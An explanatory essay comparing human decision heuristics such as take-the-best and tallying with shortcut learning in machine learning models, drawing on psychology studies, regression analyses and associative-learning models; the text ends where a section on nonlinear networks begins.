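# Do machine learning systems solve problems the way human heuristics do?

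## What do heuristics and learned shortcuts have in common at first sight?

A heuristic is a simple procedure that reaches a judgement from a few cues and ignores other information. A cue is any property of the input that a person or a model can use to guess the answer. For example, a person who judges a mountain to be far away because its outline is blurred is using a heuristic, and the blur is the cue. Psychologists have studied these procedures intensively since the 1970s because heuristics seem to account for much of what people do when they lack the time or knowledge to work a problem out.

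Machine learning researchers have found something similar in statistical learners. A statistical learner is a system that adjusts its parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce its prediction error on examples. The term covers systems from linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs, to large neural networks. Such a system may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call a learned rule a shortcut if it does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Psychologists also describe heuristics as mental shortcuts, and some researchers treat heuristics and learned shortcuts as versions of one thing.

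### Two traditions of research on heuristics

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied heuristics through the errors they cause. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three heuristics that people use to assess probabilities and predict values, and the biases (systematic errors) that result. They explained how a useful cue can produce a bias with the example of judging a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks. Blur is generally a good guide to distance, but a person who relies on it will judge mountains to be farther away than they are on hazy days and nearer than they are on clear ones.

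The 1974 article did not define a heuristic. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gave a definition he had developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. On this account, people judge by a heuristic when they have to assess one attribute of a thing and substitute a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. Kahneman calls this attribute substitution. For example, someone who has to estimate what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead consider how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. Kahneman stresses that people know what the question was but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

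A 1973 experiment shows how closely people's answers can follow the substitute. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., a tidy-minded and unsociable man who liked corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to suit the smaller fields, so the average answers of the two groups were negatively correlated (−0.65). Graduate students in psychology then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each, after reading that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from his high school years. Because this evidence was so weak, they should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields. Instead, their average ranking matched the ranking by resemblance almost exactly, with a correlation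 of 0.97. Kahneman doubts that the students simply took "likely" to mean "similar", because he thinks it very improbable that educated people's concept of probability is the same as similarity.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators emphasize how well heuristics can work. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. They dispute what they describe as the classical view, that saving effort in this way must reduce accuracy. They argue that the assumptions behind rational models often do not hold, and that a heuristic's performance in an uncertain world must be tested empirically. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make the stronger claim that a biased mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased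 mind with more elaborate methods.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, give a medical example. A short decision tree sorts incoming heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions, among them whether the patient is older than 62.5 and whether the heart is beating abnormally fast. The tree takes no account of how much older than 62.5 a patient is. It may end after the first question, and it never adds the answers together or weighs one against another. Take-the-best, the best-known heuristic of this school, works in much the same way, since it decides between two options on the first cue that separates them. A rule of this sort is "ecologically rational" if it fits the environment in which people use it, and the same rule may do badly elsewhere. (Todd and Gigerenzer adapted their tree from the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues, who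 developed methods for growing such trees from data. The line between a heuristic and the output of a statistical learner was thin from the start.)

Both camps hold that people use only part of the information, but they draw different lessons from it. Gigerenzer has argued that Tversky and Kahneman's whole approach is doubtful because, in some experiments, the errors disappear when researchers present the problem differently. Kahneman replies that some versions of a problem bring to mind a rule that contradicts the intuitive answer, and that people override the answer if the rule occurs to them early enough. Any comparison with machines therefore depends on the definition of a heuristic. A machine using one would answer the wrong question on Kahneman's definition, but on Gigerenzer's it would answer the right question from very few inputs and do well in its usual surroundings.

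### Training and testing a statistical learner

To train a neural network, engineers typically start from random parameters and feed in examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction is from the known answer. An algorithm called an optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. After many rounds, the network has a decision rule that nobody wrote. Any rule that produces the right outputs has a low loss, whatever cues it uses.

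The engineers still need to know whether the rule works on examples outside the training set. They usually split the data at random before training, use one part to train the network and hold back the rest as a test set. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any pattern that is common in one is about equally common in the other. This test detects overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples and then gets new examples wrong. But it cannot detect a shortcut, because if grass surrounds nearly every cow in the training photographs, it also surrounds nearly every cow in the test photographs, and a grass detector scores about as well as a cow detector.

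*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when location no longer matched category, which showed that it had been relying on location. People typically go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right rule. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this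 shortcut.

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Only a test that includes such a shift can distinguish a shortcut from the rule the engineers intended. Shifts also occur outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess.

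In the stars-and-moons pictures, shape and location point to the right answer equally often, so their predictivity is the same and cannot explain why the network relied on location. The remaining factor is salience, which is how easily a learner picks up a cue, apart from how well the cue predicts. In Kahneman's human example, when a large green letter and a small blue one appear together, "green" comes to mind first, although an instruction to look for the smaller letter can reverse the effect. Some machine learning papers call salience "availability", which is easily confused with Tversky and Kahneman's "availability heuristic", the habit of judging how frequent or probable a thing is by how easily instances come to mind. "Saliency maps" mark the parts of an image that draw people's eyes or, in work on explaining models, the parts that most affected a model's output. Neither kind of map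 measures salience in the sense used here.

### Rats, students and the general claim

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts are not peculiar to machines, and their first example is an experiment with laboratory rats. The rats had learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The researchers found that the rats were relying on the different smells of the paints instead of their sight. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, call such behaviour unintended cue learning.

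The story makes the idea vivid, but it is weak evidence. Nicholas Rawlins told it to Felix Wichmann, a co-author of the paper, in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. Geirhos and colleagues cite no published experiment for it and give no figures.

Geirhos and colleagues draw another parallel with education. An imaginary student, Alice, spends weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while her classmate Bob memorizes the chapter the night before the exam. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, and Bob does better. Education researchers call Bob's approach surface learning, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which it helped students on multiple-choice exams but tended not to help them on essay questions. A teacher who sets only multiple-choice exams, like an engineer who tests only on data similar to the training data, can't tell from a high score what produced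 it.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from these parallels that shortcut learning "appears to be a ubiquitous characteristic of learning systems, biological and artificial alike". Elsewhere in the paper they say only that it may be common to such systems. The more cautious claim seems right, because they cite dozens of studies of networks but, for biological systems, mainly an anecdote about rats and some findings about exams. They also report that people recognise an object faster when it appears in its expected setting, but that the loss of that setting harms people's judgements much less than it harms a network's.

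Geirhos and colleagues write about shortcuts but say little about the psychology of heuristics. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) connect the two directly in *Why we need biased AI*. They suggest that a network's shortcut is the artificial counterpart of the one-clever-cue heuristic, in which an animal bases a decision on a single helpful cue. Their example is the gaze heuristic, which lets an animal or a person chase something in flight by keeping the angle of gaze steady while running, without computing a trajectory. In their view, the pneumonia classifier was ecologically rational in Gigerenzer's sense because it did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained for, and they blame the experimenters for supplying too narrow a dataset. They expect that people learn shortcuts too, though probably not the same ones.

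Fabi and Hagendorff offer this as an assumption and report no experiment to test it. The comparison also leaves out a difference between the two rules. The gaze heuristic works in every field because the geometry of flight ties the angle of gaze to where the object will land. The metal token has no such tie to the state of a patient's lungs. It predicts pneumonia only as long as the mix of patients at each hospital stays the same, which makes it a spurious cue, one whose link to the answer can break while the cause of the illness stays the same. Calling both rules ecologically rational only restates that each works in certain settings, without explaining why the gaze heuristic carries over to new places and the metal token does not.

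### Acquisition, use and failure

The claim that heuristics and shortcuts are the same kind of process conflates three questions: whether they are alike in how a learner acquires a cue, in how it uses the cue in a decision, and in how the cue fails. They may be alike in some of these respects and not others.

So far, heuristics and learned shortcuts resemble each other mostly in how they fail. A person who judges distance by blur makes mistakes in haze, much as the pneumonia classifier makes mistakes at a new hospital. Both keep using a cue after it has stopped tracking the answer. Kahneman counts two errors in the human case, a mistaken impression and a failure to check it, because people can see that the day is hazy and know enough to correct for it, but mostly don't. This distinction may have no counterpart in the machine. The stars-and-moons network had no knowledge it could use to correct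 itself, because its training pictures gave it no reason to prefer shape.

Similar failures can also have different origins. Fabi and Hagendorff trace human heuristics to evolution and experience. The rats learned from the outcomes of their own maze runs, and Bob presumably had some idea of what the exam would be like. A network learns its cues from a fixed set of labelled examples, through small corrections that lower its average error. These processes could produce the same cues, but a shared tendency to fail under new conditions does not show that they do.

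The use of a cue in the decision itself is the least settled of the three. A doctor using the heart attack tree can literally ignore information. If the first answer decides the matter, the doctor can skip the other questions and save the effort of looking up those cues. A neural network normally processes every pixel of an image, whether or not it affects the answer. Fabi and Hagendorff describe networks in two ways that are hard to reconcile, as systems that take all available information into account and as systems that use one clever cue. Both descriptions can be true if "ignore" can mean either leaving a cue unexamined, as the doctor does, or processing it but giving it a weight close to zero. A cue ignored in the second sense takes as much computation as any other but has almost no effect on the answer. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that ignore information in this second sense,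 whose decisions depend on a single predictive pixel.

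## Can human decision heuristics be written as statistical learning?

Psychologists have written two heuristics, take-the-best and tallying, as procedures exact enough to compare with a statistical model step by step. Both predict which of two options will rank higher on something not yet observed, as when guessing which of two football teams will win a match. The usual statistical approach is a weighted sum of the cues, the known facts about each option. Under some conditions, a weighted sum produces exactly the same choices as one of the heuristics, which is the strongest formal support for treating heuristics and statistical models as one kind of process.

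### Take-the-best and tallying step by step

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes the take-the-best heuristic, and *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) breaks it down into three rules. The search rule is to look up cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid. A cue's validity is its success rate in past pairs where it favoured one of the options, which is R / (R + W) for a cue that was right R times and wrong W times. The stopping rule is to end the search at the first cue that favours one option, and the decision rule is to pick that option. If no cue favours either option, the person guesses.

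Gigerenzer and colleagues apply these rules to homelessness rates in American cities. The most valid of their six cues was rent control, with a validity of 0.90. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so take-the-best stops at the first cue and correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. New York also had rent control, so the heuristic incorrectly picks New York over Chicago. The number of cues searched depends on the pair, and comparing Los Angeles with New York takes all six because they differ only on the last, public housing.

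In tallying, which psychologists also call equal weighting, a person counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more. This requires knowing the direction of each cue but not its validity. The person can look up the cues in any order and does not stop early.

The two heuristics can make different predictions. Suppose someone wants to predict the winner of a football match from league position (validity 0.8), recent goals (0.7) and home advantage (0.6). Team A is higher in the league, while team B has scored more goals lately and is playing at home. Take-the-best stops at league position, the most valid cue, and picks A. Tallying counts two cues for B and one for A, so it picks B.

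A weighted sum could favour A or B, depending on the weights. If each cue's weight is its validity, the sum favours B by 1.3 to 0.8. Another common weight is the log-odds of the validity, ln(v / (1 − v)), which gives weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. B's two cues then total about 1.25, less than A's 1.39, so the sum favours A. If home advantage had a validity of 0.65 instead, its weight would be 0.62 and B's total would be 1.47, so the sum would favour B, but take-the-best would still pick A.

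| Procedure | For A | For B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | first cue | not needed | A |
| Tallying | 1 | 2 | B |
| Sum of validities | 0.80 | 1.30 | B |
| Sum of log-odds | 1.39 | 1.25 | A |
| Sum of log-odds, third validity 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.47 | B |

Log-odds weights have a justification that raw validities lack. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) explains that log-odds weights give the best possible choices if the cues are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes. In the football example, it puts the odds on A at 4 × 3/7 × 2/3, or 8 to 7, a probability of about 53% if neither team was favoured before considering the cues. Someone who looked only at league position would also choose A, but would put the probability at 80%. The independence assumption is also doubtful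 here, because teams near the top of a league tend to score a lot of goals.

In *Fast, frugal and fit* (2002), Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out when take-the-best and a weighted sum must make the same choices. Both have to rank the cues in the same order, each cue has to be either present or absent, and each weight has to exceed the sum of all the later ones, as in the series 4, 2, 1. The first cue that separates the options then determines the choice, because the remaining cues together cannot outweigh it. The log-odds weights in the first version of the football example meet the condition on weights, since 1.39 exceeds 1.25 and 0.85 exceeds 0.41. With a third validity of 0.65, they no longer do. Tallying is simpler to translate, because it is a weighted sum with equal weights.

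Few real datasets meet Martignon and Hoffrage's condition, but the heuristic and the weighted sum usually make the same choice. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as ecology, medicine and sport, after reducing every cue to two values. On average, 17% of the sums fitted to a dataset had weights of the required form. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue to separate a pair led to the same choice as the full sum in 96% of pairs. With the original numerical cues, the figure was 85%.

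The choices agree so often because strong conflicts between cues are rare. Şimşek compares a pile of 6 one-dollar coins, 4 half-dollars and 2 ten-cent pieces with a pile of 3, 5 and 1. Anyone who knows the order of the coins' values can tell that the first pile is worth more, because it has more dollar coins, more dollar and half-dollar coins combined, and more coins overall. With two-valued cues, the order of the weights settled 87% of pairs this way on average. In such pairs take-the-best and a full regression agree, and tallying agrees too unless it finds a tie. However, Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted regression. The study shows that a person who knew only these could copy most of the regression's choices, but it does not explain how the person would learn them.

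### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

Advocates of heuristics also report "less-is-more effects", in which a method that ignores information predicts better than one that uses all of it. The best-known evidence is a comparison that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1999. They tested take-the-best, tallying, multiple regression and a heuristic called Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. The 20 prediction problems had 3 to 19 cues each and included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates.

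The contest tested fitting and prediction separately. In the homelessness problem, for example, the researchers drew half of 50 cities at random, trained each method on pairs of those cities, and tested it on pairs from the other half. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that regression was the most accurate method on the cities used for training, but take-the-best was the most accurate on the new ones. The same pattern held on average across the 20 problems, although the two search heuristics looked up fewer than a third of the cues.

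Statisticians explain such reversals by splitting a method's error into parts. When the same method is trained on many different samples from the same source, its bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions scatter from sample to sample. For squared error, the expected error on new cases is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no method can predict. A flexible method can have little bias and still predict badly, because its predictions change so much from one small sample to the next. A rigid method often has some bias, but its predictions change less.

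Regression has high variance in small samples because it estimates what each cue adds to the others. If league position and recent goals usually agree, only the few matches in which they disagree show which one matters. Take-the-best avoids this problem by judging each cue on its own. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that a cue's validity can itself be derived from a simple regression. With cues and outcomes coded as 1 and −1 (and 0 where a cue favours neither option), a regression on one cue alone gives a cue with validity v a weight of 2v − 1, so a validity of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.6. Take-the-best therefore learns from data much as a regression does, but it ignores how the cues relate to one another.

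Ignoring those relations can help even when choosing the order in which to search the cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test of judging which of two German cities had more inhabitants, using nine cues. One method tried every possible order of the cues and kept the one that did best on half of the cities. On the other half, simply ordering the cues by validity was more accurate than using that order.

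Take-the-best's advantage over regression depends on the size of the training sample. Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the house-price data from the 1999 contest, which cover 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after training on 20 pairs of houses, but worse after training on 100. They split the data by pairs, so a house in a test pair could also have appeared in training, which makes the test easier than predicting the prices of unfamiliar houses. The reversal is to be expected, because a larger sample reduces variance but not the bias of a rigid method.

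Binz and colleagues report findings by Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia that take-the-best tends to do well when cue validities differ widely, and equal weighting when they are similar. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006) found in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons* that take-the-best tends to beat tallying with a plausible number of interdependent cues, though it can also lose to tallying or even to Minimalist.

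Ordinary regression is a weak method by the standards of machine learning, and researchers disagree about how heuristics compare with stronger ones. Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) tested a neural network, a decision-tree algorithm and two models that judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones. They concluded that less-is-more effects occur mostly when data are scarce. Later comparisons, including one by Henry Brighton (2006), found that take-the-best predicted better than all its competitors. Binz and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how the methods were scored. The earlier work tested them on the whole dataset, including the cases used for training, which favours methods that fit those cases closely. Brighton's result is better evidence here because the question is how well each method handles new cases.

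However, in another comparison on the 20 problems, which Gigerenzer and colleagues also report, Martignon and Kathryn Laskey found that a Bayesian network, which estimates the important dependencies between cues, predicted slightly better than take-the-best. Take-the-best came within three percentage points of the network on average, and naive Bayes fell between them. The contest also put regression at a disadvantage by reducing numerical cues to "above the median" or "below the median". A method that can use the size of a difference loses more from this than a heuristic that only checks which option has the cue. Şimşek's weighted sums were right in 79% of pairs on average with the numerical cues and 74% with the two-valued ones.

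### Heuristics as the extreme end of regression

Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no effort to use. Parpart and colleagues reject this claim. They agree that heuristics can beat ordinary regression, but they argue that when the sample is small, it is always better to keep all the information and give it less weight than to discard some of it.

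The starting point is ridge regression, a standard way to reduce variance. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant, so it uses large weights only when they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. This is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior, a belief about the weights held before seeing any data. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and a larger constant corresponds to a narrower curve.

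Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the direction of each cue is known in advance. Being higher in the league, for example, can help a team's chances but never harm them. This cuts off half of each bell curve. As the curves get narrower, all the weights shrink towards zero, and the data have less and less influence on them. But a choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. If η is the width of the curve before the cut, each weight divided by η approaches the same average size, √(2/π), or about 0.8, so the weights become equal relative to one another and the model approaches tallying. With very wide curves, the model becomes an ordinary regression whose weights must have the right signs.

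Tallying and regression are thus two ends of one scale, and Parpart and colleagues tested the points in between on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, where the dataset was large enough. An intermediate prior gave the best predictions in every dataset at every sample size. Regression also predicted better than tallying, contrary to the usual less-is-more result, but the usual result held when the models had to learn the directions of the cues from the training data. Much of regression's disadvantage in small samples therefore seems to come from getting the signs of weights wrong.

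These results count against the strong version of less-is-more, since a model that used every cue did better than tallying in all 20 datasets. However, the best strength for the prior is harder to find before the test than after it. A learner would have to estimate it from the same small sample or from experience with similar problems. Counting cues might still be a good choice for someone without that experience.

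Statisticians often use another penalty, the lasso, to reduce many weights to exactly zero. Parpart and colleagues found that when the directions of the cues are known, the lasso also leads to tallying, not to a single-cue rule like take-the-best. To derive take-the-best, they built a second model that makes a copy of the outcome for each cue. A strong prior suppresses each cue's influence on the other cues' copies. In the limit, each copy depends only on its own cue, with a weight that reflects the cue's validity.

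The model still needs a rule for turning several predictions into one choice. It makes the same choices as take-the-best if it follows the largest prediction, and the same choices as tallying if it follows the majority. Parpart and colleagues added each rule by hand. Their prior explains why someone might ignore the overlap between cues, but the model decides on one cue because of the added rule.

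### Heuristics that a trained network discovers

Binz and colleagues tested whether a heuristic would emerge, without specifying one in advance, in a network trained to make good choices with limited resources. They used meta-learning, in which a system practises on many small learning problems until it becomes good at learning new ones. Each problem consisted of ten choices between two options with four numerical cues, and the weights of the cues changed only between problems. After each choice, the network received the right answer and revised its estimate of the weights. After training, its own parameters stayed fixed, and it handled new problems through its internal activity alone.

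Training minimised the network's prediction error plus a complexity penalty, which was the number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters multiplied by a constant called β. Raising β from zero, where complexity was unpenalised, forced the network to use a simpler procedure for estimating weights.

The result depended on what the training problems had in common. In one version, the cues always came in order of importance, but a high value could count for or against an option. In another, the order was random, but high values always counted in an option's favour. A third version had neither regularity. Binz and colleagues then measured the inequality of the network's weights using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all the weights are equal, and with four cues it reaches 0.75 if one cue has all the weight.

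When the ranking of the cues was known, the resource-limited network put nearly all the weight on the first cue. When the cues' directions were known, it weighted them nearly equally. When neither was known, it used various weighted combinations. Networks without the complexity penalty tended towards the same heuristics in the first few choices, but moved to more elaborate weights as they saw more examples. In these simulations, the heuristics came from the combination of a suitable environment and a limit on complexity.

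Binz and colleagues gave students in Marburg the same problems, presented as contests between aliens. The students could see all the cue values at no cost.

- With a known ranking, a single-cue rule described 23 of 28 participants best.
- With known directions, equal weighting described all 24 participants best.
- With neither, many people did little better than chance, so the researchers reduced the number of cues to two. The meta-learned model then described 22 of 27 participants best.

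The samples are small, but the first two results are unusually clear for this field, and the simulations had predicted them. People whose choices matched a simpler network also tended to respond faster, which supports the idea that the complexity penalty reflects a real human limit. But the researchers told participants that the cues were in order of importance, or that high values were always good. The experiments therefore show that people use such knowledge much as the network does, but not how they acquire it outside the laboratory, where they may have to adjust the weight of each cue gradually after making mistakes.

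Binz and colleagues also had to use their judgement in choosing the training problems, and they drew the weights from a bell curve. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, tried to make the problems more like those of everyday life. They asked Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, to invent prediction problems with named features and plausible numbers, such as predicting body weight from calorie intake. The idea is that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned which quantities are related in the world. For decisions between two options, they generated about 7,000 problems for each of the three conditions, trained networks on them, and tested the networks on Binz and colleagues' problems.

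The order of the results was the same. The average Gini coefficient was 0.34 after training on ranked cues, 0.07 after training on cues with known directions, and 0.18 with neither. Jagadish and colleagues call the first a one-reason strategy, but 0.34 is less than half of the possible maximum. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of 0.38, and even with those weights, a large difference on the later cues can outweigh a small difference on the first when cues are numerical. The network gave the top cue the most weight but did not come close to relying on it alone. One would expect this from Binz and colleagues' simulations, because Jagadish and colleagues put no limit on complexity.

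Their network predicted human choices well. In the two versions of the experiment without ranking or direction, it best explained the choices of more participants than a single-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network or a meta-learner trained on hand-made problems did. Binz and colleagues' resource-limited network was not tested, so the comparison cannot show whether realistic problems matter more than limited resources. For the other two versions, the prompts to the language model had asked for ranked or positively correlated features, so the resulting problems are weak evidence of how often people meet such conditions in daily life.

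A newer result suggests that people may not switch between separate heuristics. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used language models to propose theories of choice, design experiments to tell them apart, and run the experiments on people recruited online. In ten experiments with two-valued cues and 250 participants, the most successful theory was a weighted sum in which each weight is the cue's validity raised to a power that differs from person to person. A power of 0 makes all the weights equal, which is tallying. A power of 1 gives the sum of validities, and a large power lets the most valid cue dominate, as in take-the-best. In the original football example, the predicted choice changes from B to A at a power between 3 and 4.

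In an older experiment by other researchers, the single formula also predicted choices better than take-the-best, tallying or the plain sum of validities. A rival theory, in which people alternate between take-the-best and a weighted sum, fitted the ten experiments less well. These results are consistent with an earlier suggestion by Parpart and colleagues that heuristics may describe people's choices well because they resemble a more flexible strategy.

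### Stopping the search and weighing every cue

All these models are judged by the choices they make. Parpart and colleagues say they set aside how a mind would carry out the calculation. But take-the-best is also a claim about how a person reaches a choice. A person who follows it in the football example checks league position and never finds out who is playing at home. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 needs all three cues each time, but it gives the same answer for every possible pair of teams, so no one could distinguish the two methods from choices alone.

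Psychologists therefore also record how people search. In a common set-up, participants click to reveal cue values hidden on a screen. Binz and colleagues review this work and find that people behave more like users of take-the-best when information takes time, money or effort to get. In one experiment where participants had to recall the cues from memory, take-the-best described 72% of them when their working memory was under heavy load and 56% when it was not. In another study, though, few people followed the heuristic exactly, even when fees for information were high. Other researchers found that how long people search depends on the evidence they have gathered so far, whereas take-the-best stops at the first cue that differs between the options, however weak that cue is.

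When all the information is in plain view, most studies find that people combine several cues, and they can do so quickly. In *Fast and effective*, 26 participants chose between job candidates rated on three to five dimensions of differing importance. They took about a second and a half per choice and were right about 86% of the time. Some psychologists suspect that the click-to-reveal method discourages people from combining cues this quickly. Binz and colleagues' first experiment is an exception, since most participants relied on one cue although the other three were on the screen. But it did not test whether people stop searching early, because numerical cues almost always differ between two options, so the researchers' single-cue rule uses the top-ranked cue and involves no search.

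An ordinary trained network does not search either, since it processes every input even when the first cue is decisive. A penalty for complexity can remove many of its connections, but this happens during training, and the smaller network still runs in full on every case. Binz and colleagues interpret the penalty as the amount of storage a procedure needs, whereas a person who stops looking up cues early saves effort on the decision at hand. Some statistical learners can stop early, however. A decision tree grown from data can end after one question, like the tree for heart attack patients.

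## What makes a learner pick one cue over another?

A learner can find out which cues matter by making predictions and correcting its mistakes. The best-known rule for this kind of learning comes from experiments on animals, and it is mathematically the same as the method engineers use to train the simplest neural networks. It explains how two cues that predict an outcome equally well can end up with very different influence.

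### Learning from a shared error

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a neutral signal, such as a tone, comes before an important event, such as food or a shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for this process in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call it the most influential theory of associative learning. Each cue has a strength V, which is how much it leads the animal to expect the event. After a trial, the strength of cue A changes by

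ΔV_A = α_A × β × (λ − V_total)

Here λ is the most strength the event can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present. The prediction error is λ − V_total. α is the cue's salience and β is a learning rate for the event, and both lie between 0 and 1. Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue by itself. In Rescorla and Wagner's model, all the cues on a trial share one error, so what an animal learns about a cue depends on which other cues accompany it.

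Suppose a bright light with a salience of 0.4 and a faint tone with a salience of 0.1 always come together before food. Both start with no strength, and β and λ are 1. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light gains 0.4 and the tone 0.1. The error is now 0.5, so the second trial adds 0.2 and 0.05. The light gains four times as much as the tone on every trial, so when the total reaches 1 and learning stops, the light has 80% of the strength and the tone has 20%. If the tone had always come alone, it would eventually have reached 100%. Psychologists call this effect overshadowing, and Technology Networks describes the cues as sharing a fixed amount of strength.

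The rule also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats. He first gave the rats a shock after one stimulus, then added a second stimulus and gave them the same shock after the pair. The rats learned very little about the second stimulus. In the example above, ten trials with the light alone would reduce the error to 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.006. A tone added then could gain only a fifth of what was left, about 0.001, however long the training went on. The animal would learn little about the tone, even though the tone is a good predictor, because almost no error would remain to learn from.

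Nicholas Mackintosh proposed another explanation of blocking in 1975. He suggested that animals learn to pay less attention to cues that predict an event worse than the other cues present. On his account, each cue has its own error, and a rat learns little about the added stimulus because it stops paying attention to it. Pearce and Bouton cite experiments supporting each theory and conclude that blocking probably has several causes. The shared error is therefore a good but incomplete first model of how animals learn cues.

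### The same rule in a linear model

Gradient descent is the standard training method. In a linear model, such as a regression, it changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, a training step changes the weight w of an input x by

Δw = η × (y − prediction) × x

where y is the right answer and η is the learning rate. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, writes the Rescorla-Wagner rule in this form, with x equal to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Engineers know it as the Widrow-Hoff or delta rule. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, researchers often build this rule into neural network models of learning to make them equivalent to Rescorla and Wagner's.

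The scale of a cue acts as its salience. Suppose the input is s instead of 1 when a cue is present. The cue contributes V = s × w to the prediction. A training step changes the weight w by η × error × s, so it changes V by η × error × s². This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a salience of s². The scale counts twice because a larger input causes a larger correction to the weight, and the model then multiplies the corrected weight by that input. If one cue has twice the scale of another, its salience is four times as high. If two such cues always occur together and both weights start at zero, they end up with 80% and 20% of the influence, like the light and the tone.

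### When the cues sometimes come apart

Salience has this lasting effect only because the light and the tone always occur together. The data then determine the sum of their strengths but not how to divide it between them. Any division that adds up to 1 predicts perfectly, so training stops at the first one it reaches.

Suppose instead that the tone comes alone on one trial in ten, chosen at random, and no food follows. Food now follows the tone only 90% of the time. Only a strength of 1 for the light and 0 for the tone predicts every trial correctly. The table shows the average strengths that the rule produces over many random orders of the trials, with β still at 1.

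| Trials | Faint light (0.1) | Loud tone (0.4) | Bright light (0.4) | Faint tone (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the tone is the more salient cue, the learner at first relies mostly on the worse predictor. But the trials with the tone alone keep producing errors, which gradually shift strength to the light. The final strengths are the same in both cases because learning settles when the average correction to every cue is zero, and salience only multiplies the corrections. For a linear learner whose cues don't always occur together, salience therefore affects how quickly it learns but not what it finally learns. Salience can still matter a great deal if training stops early.

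### Salience against predictivity in neural networks

Most neural networks are not linear, because the hidden layers between input and output contain units whose output is typically not proportional to their input. A ReLU unit, for example, passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether salience, which they call availability, has a lasting effect on such networks even when the cues indicate different answers.

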